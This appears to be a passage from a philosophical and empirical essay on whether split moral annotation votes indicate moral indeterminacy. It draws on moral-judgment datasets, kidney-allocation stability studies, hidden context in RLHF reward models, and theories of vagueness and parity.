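Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, collected such contexts on a much larger scale. Setting a fire, for example, becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". Their dataset has 1.2 million entries covering 115,000 everyday actions. About half the entries are contexts, and the rest explain why a context matters. Of the 578,000 contexts, 266,000 make an action more acceptable and 312,000 less. Language models wrote the contexts, and a filter trained on human ratings removed the weak ones. When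 people checked a sample of 1,000, they judged 85.9% of the contexts valid.

The dataset shows that moral verdicts on a wide range of actions can depend on details that a short description leaves out. It does not show how much actual disagreement comes from such details, because missing facts divide annotators only if they fill them in differently. Kicking a dog can be fine, for example to push it out of the way of a car, but nearly everyone who reads "he kicked his dog" will picture something worse and mark it "wrong".

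To find out whether annotators disagree because they assume different facts, researchers could ask them what they assumed. But people who assume permission may also be more lenient in general. A better test would be to tell annotators, at random, either that Ann had permission or that she did not. Suppose the two groups split 40–60 and 60–40. Stating the fact would reduce the entropy only from 1 bit to 0.97, so the missing fact would explain just 0.03 bits. Most of the apparent effect of the assumption would have come from differences between the people who made it and those who didn't.

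### Hidden context in preference learning

Missing context also affects chatbots, whose developers often show people two responses and ask which is better. They train a model on these choices to give each response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The scoring model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, which gives the probability that someone prefers response *a* to response *b* as

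$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

where *u* is the score. The formula gives each response one score for everybody, and puts any inconsistency in the choices down to noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the choices also depend on hidden context, meaning something the model does not receive. It replaces the single score *u*(*a*) with *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context. A person in context *z* picks the response with the higher value, or chooses at random if the values are equal. The observed share of people who prefer *a* to *b* is then an average over all contexts.

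"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" lists four kinds of hidden context. People may know something that the model being trained does not, developers may combine labels collected for different purposes, annotators may have different preferences, and individuals may make random errors. The paper's formal model treats all four the same way, so a model trained only on people's choices could not tell them apart without further assumptions.

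Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up. Borda count is essentially the voting rule that MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral theories that only rank options.

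Suppose annotators compare three things Ann could do about her suspicions: confront her partner, wait, or read his messages. Sixty per cent rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other forty per cent rank waiting first, reading his messages second and confronting him last.

| Option | Wins against the other two options | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Confront him | 60% against waiting, 60% against reading | 60% |
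| Wait | 40% against confronting, 100% against reading | 70% |
| Read his messages | 40% against confronting, 0% against waiting | 20% |

The model will score waiting above confronting, even though most annotators prefer confronting. If the developers had excluded reading the messages from the comparisons, confronting would have scored above waiting. So the order of two options can depend on a third option that hardly anyone supports.

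The learned scores can also differ from the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average but loses the comparison 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method could always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much.

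A middling score can mean either that everyone finds a response mediocre or that people in some contexts love it while people in others hate it. To distinguish these cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each response. They stress that the range reflects hidden context, not a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons need not narrow it. The range therefore resembles aleatoric uncertainty, though recording the context would reduce it.

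Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of chatbot responses. For half the pairs, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The scoring model's input did not include which criterion the annotators had used. The researchers measured the effect with *r*<sup>2</sup>, the proportion of variation in the scores that the responses explain, so a lower value indicates more hidden context. They tried two forms of the model, one predicting a mean and variance and the other a probability for each of several fixed scores.

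| Training labels | *r*<sup>2</sup>, mean and variance | *r*<sup>2</sup>, fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms detected the mixture, but they gave different estimates of how much of the variation in the helpfulness labels comes from hidden context, 11% and 37%. The drop is therefore more reliable than the figures. A low *r*<sup>2</sup> also doesn't show what the hidden context is, which the researchers already knew in this experiment.

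Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary scoring models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response to a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness labels. With the fixed-score form, ranking responses by a very low score in their predicted range instead of the average cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, and the model recognised helpful responses equally well.

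This division has nothing to do with indeterminacy, although more of the same labels would not remove it. One response can be more helpful while the other is less harmful, and both facts can be determinate. The annotators seemed to disagree because they were answering different questions.

### The same person on different days

Even if everyone has the same facts and answers the same question, a single vote per person cannot show whether people disagree with one another or are each undecided. The votes will split about evenly if half the annotators always mark Ann "wrong" and half never do, but also if every annotator is torn and effectively answers at random. Researchers have to ask the same people more than once to distinguish these cases.

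Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and made 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of their features changed so that people would be less likely to notice. Three pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial. The first study had 19 participants who answered enough questions to be included, and the second had 52.

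Participants departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time on average for controversial pairs, and at most 1% of the time for the easy pairs in the second study. Individuals ranged from complete consistency to an even split, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the repeated pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer.

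One of the controversial pairs shows how to separate people from occasions. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week and has a normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. Participants chose A 63.2% of the time and B 36.8%, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The context identity applies again, with the person as the context:

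$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid \text{person})+I(Y;\text{person}).$$

For this pair, the average stability was 85.8%. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a participant's answers that match that participant's more common choice, so it can't fall below 50%. If everyone had been exactly 85.8% stable, the entropy within each person would have been 0.59 bits. If stability varied, the average entropy would have been lower, because the entropy curve bends downwards. So fluctuation accounts for no more than about 0.59 bits, and at least 0.36 bits come from differences between participants.

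The same average also sets a lower limit of 0.28 bits on the entropy within people, which would occur if about 28% of participants chose at random and the rest never wavered. The two limits give the following rough division.

| Source | Lowest (bits) | Highest (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation within people | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Differences between people | 0.36 | 0.67 |

This is a rough calculation, not a result that Boerstler and colleagues report. It combines two averages that may weight participants differently, since some people answered more questions than others, and 52 people is a small sample. The stability figures are also slightly too high. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 repetitions would appear about 59% stable on average, instead of 50%, because one patient would usually come up more often by chance. Participants who remembered a pair may also have repeated their earlier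 answer to be consistent. Both problems hide some fluctuation, so the true difference between people could be below 0.36 bits.

Some changes in a person's answers reflect a change of mind rather than fluctuation. A participant who chose A throughout the first week, reconsidered over the weekend and chose B throughout the second would have a stability of 50%. The calculation would treat this single change of mind as random choice. Boerstler and colleagues found that statistical models fitted to a participant's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions. This suggests that some people changed how they weighed the patients' features, though it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

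Another problem with attributing the rest to values is that participants all saw the same five features but could have made different assumptions about anything else. Someone who believes that transplants often fail in overweight patients might choose A every time for that reason. The calculation counts this as a difference between people, although it is a disagreement about a medical fact.

### Models of individual annotators

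Datasets rarely record the same person answering the same question more than once. But if annotators differ in stable ways, a model given each annotator's identity should predict their answers better. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested this on 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled. For each of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, an annotator recorded whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators.

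Ren and colleagues compared BERT, a language model from 2018 that gives the same prediction for every annotator, with two versions that add an "annotator layer". The simpler version gives each annotator three numbers, which make the labels "virtue", "vice" and "neither" more or less likely regardless of the tweet. This adds only 69 numbers for each moral concern. The more flexible version also learns how each annotator responds to different features of the text. The researchers tested all three models on tweets left out of training and measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones and has a maximum of 100.

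| Model | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| Individual response to the text | 72.8 |

This is good evidence that much of the disagreement was not random, because knowing which annotator gave each label would not have helped a model predict careless clicks. The improvement was largest for purity, where the score rose from 56.3 to 72.9. The annotators also agreed less about purity than about care or fairness.

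Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects the inherent subjectivity of the task, but disagreement can also be predictable because an annotator misunderstands an instruction in the same way every time. The simpler version performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with a measure of how often each annotator used each label. So at least that part of the improvement could come from some people using the moral labels more sparingly than others, which might reflect a difference in caution rather than moral outlook.

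The annotators also worked on partly separate groups of tweets, so an annotator's identity may have helped the model by indicating a tweet's likely topic. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or background, which might have explained the differences. As in Skorski and Landowska's data, the labels record which moral concern a text expresses, not whether any act was wrong.

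The more flexible model did worse than plain BERT at predicting each tweet's combined label. Ren and colleagues computed this prediction by averaging the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, many of whom had never worked on similar tweets. Such a model can be good at predicting what a known person will say but bad at predicting how a group would divide.

### Dividing one vote among three causes

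With the right data, researchers could divide the entropy of Ann's sentence among all three causes. If *C* is the missing fact and *P* is the person answering, then

$$H(Y\mid x)=I(Y;C\mid x)+I(Y;P\mid x,C)+H(Y\mid x,C,P).$$

The terms on the right are the contributions of the missing fact, of stable differences between people who have the same facts, and of fluctuation within a person.

In the earlier figures, permission accounts for 0.53 of the 1 bit. Suppose the researchers state whether Ann had permission, ask each annotator many times, and find that everyone gives their own usual answer 98% of the time. Fluctuation then accounts for 0.14 bits, and differences between people account for the remaining 0.33 bits.

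Researchers should account for missing facts before differences between people, preferably by stating the facts. Suppose they had never stated the fact, and each annotator had silently made an assumption about it and kept to it every time. If the researchers accounted for the person first, they would attribute 0.86 bits to differences between people, and adding the assumption afterwards would explain nothing more. Annotators who had only imagined different situations would appear to have different moral views. Asking the same people repeatedly would not reveal the problem, because their assumptions would never vary.

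No study described here measured missing facts, differences between people and passing fluctuation for the same items. Pyatkin and colleagues and Rao and colleagues looked for missing facts but not for fluctuation. Boerstler and colleagues measured fluctuation but not what people assumed. Ren and colleagues modelled differences between people but did not collect repeated labels.

### What each cause means for the moral question

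If annotators disagree because a fact is missing, the question can still have a determinate answer once the fact is supplied. It may be determinately wrong for Ann to read the messages without permission and determinately fine with it. The sentence fits both cases, and the annotators may all have been right about the case they had in mind. If Ann is a real person, normally she either had permission or did not. If the dataset makers invented her, there may be no fact about permission, but that makes the description incomplete. It does not show that morality is indeterminate, just as an exam question that leaves out a necessary number does not show that arithmetic is indeterminate.

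Supplying the fact doesn't guarantee an answer, of course, because some versions of the case may still be indeterminate.

Stable differences between people are ordinary disagreement. In the version where Ann has good reason to suspect an affair, some annotators may always put privacy first, and others may always think that the suspicion justified what she did. A moral realist, a relativist and someone who accepts indeterminacy would all expect the same votes, but they may interpret them differently. The realist may say that one group is mistaken, the relativist that each group is right by its own standards, and the person who accepts indeterminacy that neither answer is determinately correct.

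We can't choose between these views by checking whether the disagreement is stable. Two radiologists may disagree about the same X-ray every time they see it, although the patient either has a fracture or does not. Two diners may disagree just as consistently about whether coriander tastes nice, and perhaps neither is mistaken. To decide which example Ann's case resembles, we need an argument about morality as well as a record of each person's judgements.

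Knowing who gave an answer also doesn't explain why they gave it. Religion, upbringing or having been spied on might account for some of the 0.33 bits in the example. If people who have the same facts, are alike in these respects and answer consistently still disagree, their disagreement is a more plausible sign of indeterminacy than the split in the original vote.

Fluctuation in one person's answers is harder to interpret, because it can come from carelessness or from real difficulty. Kraus and Kroll class inattention and unclear guidelines as noise, which researchers should reduce, and differences in belief and experience as signal, which they should keep. Wavering over a hard case fits neither category well. Two incompatible answers from the same person may look like a mistake in the data, but they could be the most accurate record available of someone who finds the considerations closely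 balanced.

In the kidney experiments, carelessness seems to be a minor cause. The same people were at least 99% stable on the easy pairs, so random clicking was probably rare. In the second study, they could also go back before confirming a choice, and did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair, whereas one would expect them to be faster if they were rushing. On the pair described above, their median time was 8 seconds, compared with 6 for their usual choice.

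Boerstler and colleagues found more direct evidence of difficulty by estimating how much weight each participant gave to each feature and using these weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants' choices tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights. A participant who often switched between two patients would therefore tend to get similar scores for them. Still, the correlation and the slower responses together make real difficulty the more likely explanation.

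A hard case can still have a determinate answer. Someone comparing two almost equal lines by eye may change their mind several times, although one line is definitely longer. Similarly, one patient may have a stronger claim to the kidney by a margin too small for people to judge reliably.

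## Testing whether the residual disagreement is moral indeterminacy

Residual disagreement is what remains after researchers have accounted for missing facts, passing fluctuation and differences between people. To test whether it indicates moral indeterminacy, we need a version of Ann's case with nothing left out.

Nearly six years ago, when Ann's partner was in hospital, he gave her the passcode to his phone and told her to read his messages and deal with anything urgent. He recovered, and neither of them mentioned the permission again. Last week Ann read his messages out of curiosity. He had never withdrawn the permission, but he had not thought about it for years, and if asked beforehand whether it still stood, he would not have known what to say. Suppose that Ann did wrong if and only if she lacked his consent, and that annotators who know all of this still divide evenly over whether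 she did wrong.

The indeterminacy claim is more plausible here than in the earlier versions, because the difficulty seems to be what counts as consent. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We don't want to say yes or no, and knowing more about the glass would not help. Many people would react the same way to Ann's old permission. Philosophers disagree about what explains this reaction, and a split vote shows very different things depending on which explanation is right.

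### Unsettled meaning

A popular explanation is that nobody has settled exactly what a vague word means. "Consent" has many sharpenings, or admissible ways of making it exact. On one, permission lasts until the person who gave it takes it back, and on another, it ends with the emergency that prompted it. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome uses a theory of this kind, supervaluation, on which a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. "Ann's partner consented" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is indeterminate. "Either he consented or he did not" is true on all of them, so it is definitely true.

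This explains why further questions to the couple would not help, and why borderline cases of most words don't trouble us. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes an apple, Kidd's Orange Red, whose breeder could not decide whether it was red. Nobody worries about whether this apple is red, since only a choice about words is at stake.

But people lose sleep over borderline moral cases, and Schoenfield thinks the theory cannot account for this. In one of her examples, a couple agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them surveys of how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data all night and conclude that the word applies to such an abortion. It would be very odd if this resolved their moral doubts. But if small changes in usage could alter what "permissible" refers to, enough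 data about usage could in principle resolve those doubts.

A dataset of moral labels is much like the anthropologist's survey. If Schoenfield is right, the dataset can't settle a borderline moral question merely by showing how people use "wrong". She allows that other people's judgments might count as testimony, but their value would then depend on how reliable those people are, as it did with the jury theorems.

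Wen defends the theory by accepting that the reference of moral words shifts with usage and arguing that a modest moral realism is compatible with this. In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud defends it differently, arguing that a realist can treat moral vagueness as a feature of language by tying the meaning of moral words to their role in reasoning about what to do. Then small differences in which acts people call "wrong" would not change what the word refers to.

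If the theory is right, one might hope that the label distribution measures how true the claim is. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) describes a respectable definition of degrees of truth, which equates a sentence's degree of truth with the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true. Suppose "consent" has ten sharpenings, on which permission lapses after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 years. Permission that is nearly six years old has lapsed on five of them, so "Ann did wrong" is true to degree 0.5.

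However, annotators may not be evenly divided among the sharpenings. If nine in ten of them have a one-year limit in mind, 90% will mark the act "wrong", but the claim will still be only half true. The label share measures how popular each sharpening is among the people who took part.

The degree of truth is itself uncertain, because it depends on how we count the sharpenings. Suppose we allow every limit between one and ten years, and give the limits between one and two years as much weight as those between five and ten, since the limit doubles across each range. Then the permission has lapsed on over three quarters of the sharpenings. We couldn't work out which way of counting is correct from any fact about the couple or the annotators.

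### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot locate. On their view, either the permission still stood last week or it lapsed at an exact moment. *Vague Value* (Dougherty, 2013) identifies the main attraction of such theories as their preservation of ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The main difficulty is believing that our messy use of words could fix such exact limits.

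Epistemicists also need to explain why nobody can find the limits. According to Schoenfield, the philosopher Timothy Williamson's explanation is that even a correct guess would be too lucky to count as knowledge. Someone could correctly guess that a bald person has fewer than 3,832 hairs, but if people had used "bald" very slightly differently, the limit would have been 3,831 and the same guess would have been wrong.

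Schoenfield objects that this explanation also makes the boundary of "permissible" depend on small details of usage, so the anthropologist could again, in principle, resolve a moral question. *Vague Value* suggests a way to avoid this. If orangutans are a natural kind, there may be an exact natural boundary between them and other animals, even though our investigations are too crude to find it. Moral reality might similarly fix the boundary of consent, however people use the word.

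Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes two further objections. If a single second can separate a permissible act from a wrong one, it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much. Some philosophers also hold that moral facts must be able to guide action, and a fact that nobody could know could not do this. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, replies that various recent arguments against epistemicism about morality fail.

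If epistemicism is true, the indeterminacy claim is always false. Ann either did wrong or did not, and the annotators' permanent split reflects ignorance. The match between the two divisions would then be nearly reversed, because the uncertainty that no amount of data could remove would correspond to moral ignorance. The system output "this question has no settled answer" would always be false.

### Indeterminacy in the world or in our attitudes

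Schoenfield concludes that moral vagueness is in the world, provided that moral facts are necessary and hold independently of how anyone thinks or speaks. She uses a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, according to which vagueness is in the world if it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

She argues by elimination that the vagueness comes from morality itself. If small changes in usage affect what "permissible" refers to, the anthropologist case arises again. If they don't, even complete and unhesitating agreement about every case would not make the word precise, and it is hard to see what else about our language could. She also rules out ignorance as the source, because epistemicists' explanations of it do not suit moral facts.

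Schoenfield argues by elimination, so her conclusion is only as plausible as the option that remains, which is vagueness in the world. Some philosophers find that option incoherent, and she offers no positive defence of it. She accepts that they could use her argument to reject moral realism or to deny that there is moral vagueness.

If she is right, the indeterminacy claim may be true, and there may be no fact about whether Ann did wrong. But the votes would be a poor guide to this, because the indeterminacy would not depend on anyone's judgment. People could agree about an indeterminate case or disagree about a determinate one.

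Gamester approaches the problem from expressivism, the theory that people who call an act wrong are expressing an attitude such as disapproval instead of describing a moral fact. On Gamester's account, someone who thinks a moral question is indeterminate believes that the facts do not warrant a verdict either way. That belief is itself a moral judgment, and people can be wrong about it.

Gamester then proposes a test for when the judgment is correct. People can improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for instance by becoming better informed and more consistent. A verdict is stable if no further improvement would make them give it up. Ann determinately did wrong if that is the only stable verdict that any reasonable person could reach in this way. The question is indeterminate if no reasonable person could reach a stable verdict, or if different people would reach opposite ones.

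This account doesn't require vague facts to explain why inquiry into a borderline case seems pointless. But expressivists may not be entitled to it. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that they cannot explain vagueness at all. Gamester also considers the worry that far too many moral questions will be indeterminate if reasonable people often disagree permanently, and replies that one can be stricter about whose outlook is reasonable.

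Gamester's account is the most favourable of these to the indeterminacy claim, because it allows that permanent disagreement can be enough to make a question indeterminate. But the disagreement has to be between reasonable people who have improved their outlook as far as they can, and annotators who have spent ten seconds on a sentence have done little to improve theirs. Someone would also have to decide which annotators are reasonable before a researcher could use their votes, and that can't be determined from the votes themselves.

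### Full facts and graded series

Researchers can't determine from label data which of these accounts is correct, but they can use several tests to rule out other explanations of a split vote. The most obvious test is to supply every fact, so that missing information can't be the cause.

Annotators who know all the facts can still be morally ignorant, as in the version where Ann has good reason to suspect an affair. It is also worth checking that annotators have taken in the facts, for example by asking them afterwards whether Ann's partner had ever withdrawn his permission.

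A second test uses a graded series of cases. Schoenfield describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. Somewhere in between, perhaps around thirty seconds, it becomes unclear whether he is doing wrong. Researchers could build a similar series for Ann by changing only the age of the permission. Suppose they get the following votes.

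| Years since her partner gave permission | Share who say "wrong" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

These results would suggest that annotators split at six years because they disagree about how long permission lasts. If the votes had been 50–50 in every row, even for recent permission, annotators would have been divided about something else, such as whether partners need permission at all.

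But a smooth shift does not rule out a sharp line. Suppose permission lapses at exactly six years, and annotators estimate this limit with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. Their votes will match the table. They will also match it if there is no limit to estimate and each annotator simply adopts one, with the adopted limits spread out in the same way. An epistemicist and a supporter of sharpenings would therefore both predict this table, and no number of extra votes would show which of them is right.

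The series also does not show where the borderline cases begin. We could count a case as borderline if its vote share is between 10% and 90%, or between 1% and 99%, and we would have no basis in the votes for preferring either range. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because the boundary between clear and borderline cases is also vague. A sudden jump in the votes would be no easier to interpret. If nearly everyone switched at five years, they might have found a moral boundary, or they might have switched there because they prefer round numbers.

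### Letting people say that there is no answer

Annotators who can choose only "wrong" or "not wrong" cannot report that a case is borderline. Researchers could add the option "no definite answer", along with "I don't know" and "not enough information" so that annotators don't choose "no definite answer" when they are unsure or need more details.

Dougherty's survey mentions Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. People who discuss whether he is a kitten will probably soon agree that he is a borderline case. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau raised the same point about morality, asking why ideal judges would not simply agree that an indeterminate question is indeterminate.

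If the annotators all recognised that Ann's case is indeterminate, they would all choose "no definite answer", and the entropy of their labels would be zero. The best evidence of indeterminacy that annotators could give would therefore have the same entropy as perfect certainty. Some realists reply that people can fail to agree on a verdict without disagreeing, because none of them holds either verdict. This seems right, but it means that widely recognised indeterminacy would not produce a vote split between firm answers of "wrong" and "not wrong".

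If every annotator chose "no definite answer", that would show what they believe about the question, but it would not prove moral indeterminacy either. An epistemicist would say they are all mistaken.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and language models use a similar option. Each of its 14 questions offered a choice between two patients who need a kidney, described by their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When people and models had to choose a patient, the less popular choice made up 17.3% of human answers across the 14 pairs, but only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the eight models with reported figures. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so in many different cases, while most of the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin flip more than the other models but still much less than people.

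Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these either, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

None of these options means that the question has no answer. "Too similar" suggests a tie, and "I need more information" suggests a missing fact. Coin flips were spread fairly evenly over the 14 pairs, although the patients in nine pairs differed in only one respect. The choice to flip a coin is ambiguous, because someone who flips between a heavier and a lighter drinker may be quite certain that drinking should not count, which is a definite moral view. The study is therefore good evidence about indecision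 but provides little evidence about indeterminacy.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. The models never expressed indecision before this training but often did afterwards, and the best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of the decisions correctly, up from 45%. But over 60% of the models' indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person was indecisive. A developer who trained a model to say "no definite answer" could easily get the same result, a model that gives this answer often but usually not when people are undecided.

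### Shared hesitation and confident division

Asking the same people the same question repeatedly, as Boerstler and colleagues did about who should get a kidney, can show whether an evenly split vote comes from annotators who are all torn or from two confident groups that disagree.

| Annotators | Chance that each says "wrong" | Overall vote | Average entropy within a person (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
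| All torn | 50% | 50–50 | 1 |
| Two confident groups | 95% in one group, 5% in the other | 50–50 | 0.29 |

Shared hesitation looks more like a response to a borderline case. People hesitate this way over Dorr's glass, and we would expect them to if they could see that neither answer was warranted. But people also hesitate over determinate questions that are hard to judge, so shared hesitation alone is not enough to show indeterminacy.

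When people who disagree are each confident, their division looks more like ordinary moral disagreement. Gamester imagines Fran, who is certain that Darryl is morally permitted to look away for thirty seconds. She thinks young children benefit so much from freedom that the extra risk is well worth it. Someone who thinks the case is indeterminate will think Fran is mistaken about the value of freedom. Neither her confidence nor her disagreement with others is evidence about whether the case has a determinate answer.

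A confident split could even come from vagueness alone. Half the annotators may assume that permission lasts until someone withdraws it, and the other half that it ends with the emergency. If it never occurs to them that "consent" has another sharpening, they will all answer confidently. To test for this, researchers could show each group the other's reasoning and ask whether people who use the word that way are making a mistake. If both groups say no, they probably see the matter as a choice between acceptable sharpenings. They could be wrong about that too, but their answers would be more informative than the original vote.

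### Small improvements

When people have to compare two options and split evenly, the options might be exactly equal. That would be a determinate answer, so it needs to be ruled out. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, illustrate the usual test with St Paul's Cathedral and the Eiffel Tower. Neither seems more impressive than the other. If they were equally impressive, a minute improvement to St Paul's would make it more impressive than the Eiffel Tower. It does not seem that it would, so they are probably not equal.

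Researchers could apply the same test to the two kidney patients from the previous section, one of whom would gain 25 years of life and the other 20. If people consider their claims equal, adding one month to the first patient's gain should make people favor that patient.

The test needs many votes when it uses label data. Suppose the claims are equal, and people judge the difference between them with random error. If an extra month is worth only a twentieth of the typical error, the first patient's share of the votes will rise from 50% to 52%. A survey needs 2,500 votes to have a standard error of one percentage point, so a survey of a hundred people would almost certainly miss the change. Researchers could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the options were not equal.

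Even a reliable result leaves several explanations open. An epistemicist might say that one patient has a slightly stronger claim, but nobody can tell which. It may be indeterminate which claim is stronger. Or the two claims may be related in some way other than one being stronger or both being equal.

### Chang and Broome on parity

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang defends a further relation, parity. She considers a choice between careers in investment banking and interior design. Each is better in some respects, and neither seems better overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either. Chang thinks they are on a par, which means that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, although none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

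If she is right, annotators could split 50–50 on which of two options is better because the form did not let them answer that neither is. That answer would be determinately true, so the split would be a sign of neither ignorance nor indeterminacy.

Chang gives two reasons for thinking that such cases are not vague. The first is that we can resolve vagueness by stipulation. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and nothing remains to be settled. But if we arbitrarily declare that banking is the better career, how the careers compare is still unsettled.

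This argument is weaker than it seems, because stipulation doesn't settle Ann's case either. Even if everyone agreed to say that consent expires after five years, it would still seem an open question whether she had wronged her partner last week. So perhaps stipulation can't settle moral questions even when they are vague. Chang anticipates this reply and asks what vagueness explains if removing it gets us no closer to an answer. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the vagueness is only in our words, but it has less force against Schoenfield, who would not expect a decision about words to change the moral facts. Chang does extend the argument to vagueness in the world, but only by assuming that stipulation can resolve that too.

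Chang's second reason is that people facing a hard choice can commit themselves to one path and later change course, even if they end up with something worse than they could have had. Suppose you choose interior design over banking, and the next day you choose a banking job without the annual bonus over interior design. You now have a worse job than the banking job you first turned down. If the comparisons between the jobs were merely vague, the two choices together would have to be a mistake. Chang thinks they need not be, so she concludes that the comparisons are not vague.

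Broome agrees that vagueness has this consequence but thinks it counts in favour of vagueness. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey on the first day and accepts a more dangerous one on the second. Broome argues as follows.

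1. On any sharpening of "better", the safe journey is either better than staying or not.
2. If it is better, the student was wrong to stay on the first day.
3. If it is not better, staying is at least as good as the safe journey, and so better than the dangerous one. The student was then wrong to leave on the second day.
4. On every sharpening, therefore, he made a wrong choice. It is definitely true that he went wrong, even though it may be indeterminate when.

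Broome adds that the student should be less inclined to take the dangerous journey than the safe one. Vagueness can explain this, since there are more sharpenings on which the safe journey is better than staying. If both journeys are "neither better nor worse" than staying, they have the same status, and the difference is harder to explain. Broome accepts Chang's suggestion that the student could gain a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. But he points out that people can choose without committing themselves, which Chang also accepts, and that the puzzle then returns.

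The disagreement depends largely on whether the student did anything wrong, and intuitions about that are not very firm. Broome thinks it is permissible for the student to leave on the second day if he now regrets having stayed. The wrong might lie mostly in the earlier choice. There is also a dispute about whether the case for parity relies on vagueness. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that another of Chang's arguments relies illicitly on the vagueness of "is comparable with".

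Both ideas could be needed. Chang agrees that moral words can be vague when we draw a line among very similar cases, as in the series of permissions of different ages. The conflict between a partner's privacy and Ann's suspicion of an affair is more like the choice of career, because it involves two different kinds of consideration. *Vague Value* points out that parity can also have vague limits. If Michelangelo and Mozart are on a par in creativity, a much less creative Michelangelo would not be on a par with Mozart, but there seems to be no exact point at which the parity ends. Annotators could be evenly divided in all of these cases.

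### Even splits and unanimous votes

A vote can be split or not, whether the question is determinate or indeterminate. The indeterminacy claim would be useful if split votes and indeterminate questions usually occurred together.

| | Even split (1 bit) | Unanimous vote (0 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinate question** | Whether slavery is wrong, in a country divided over it | Whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun |
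| **Indeterminate question** | Whether Ann did wrong, when annotators use different sharpenings of "consent" | Whether Ann did wrong, when all annotators lean slightly the same way |

In a hypothetical country, half the people approve of slavery. Everyone knows how enslaved people live and gives the same answer every time, and the split persists however many people are surveyed. A model trained on their votes would correctly estimate one bit of aleatoric uncertainty. Slavery would still be determinately wrong. Its supporters have no doubt overlooked something or reasoned badly, but that is a moral assessment of them, which the votes do not contain.

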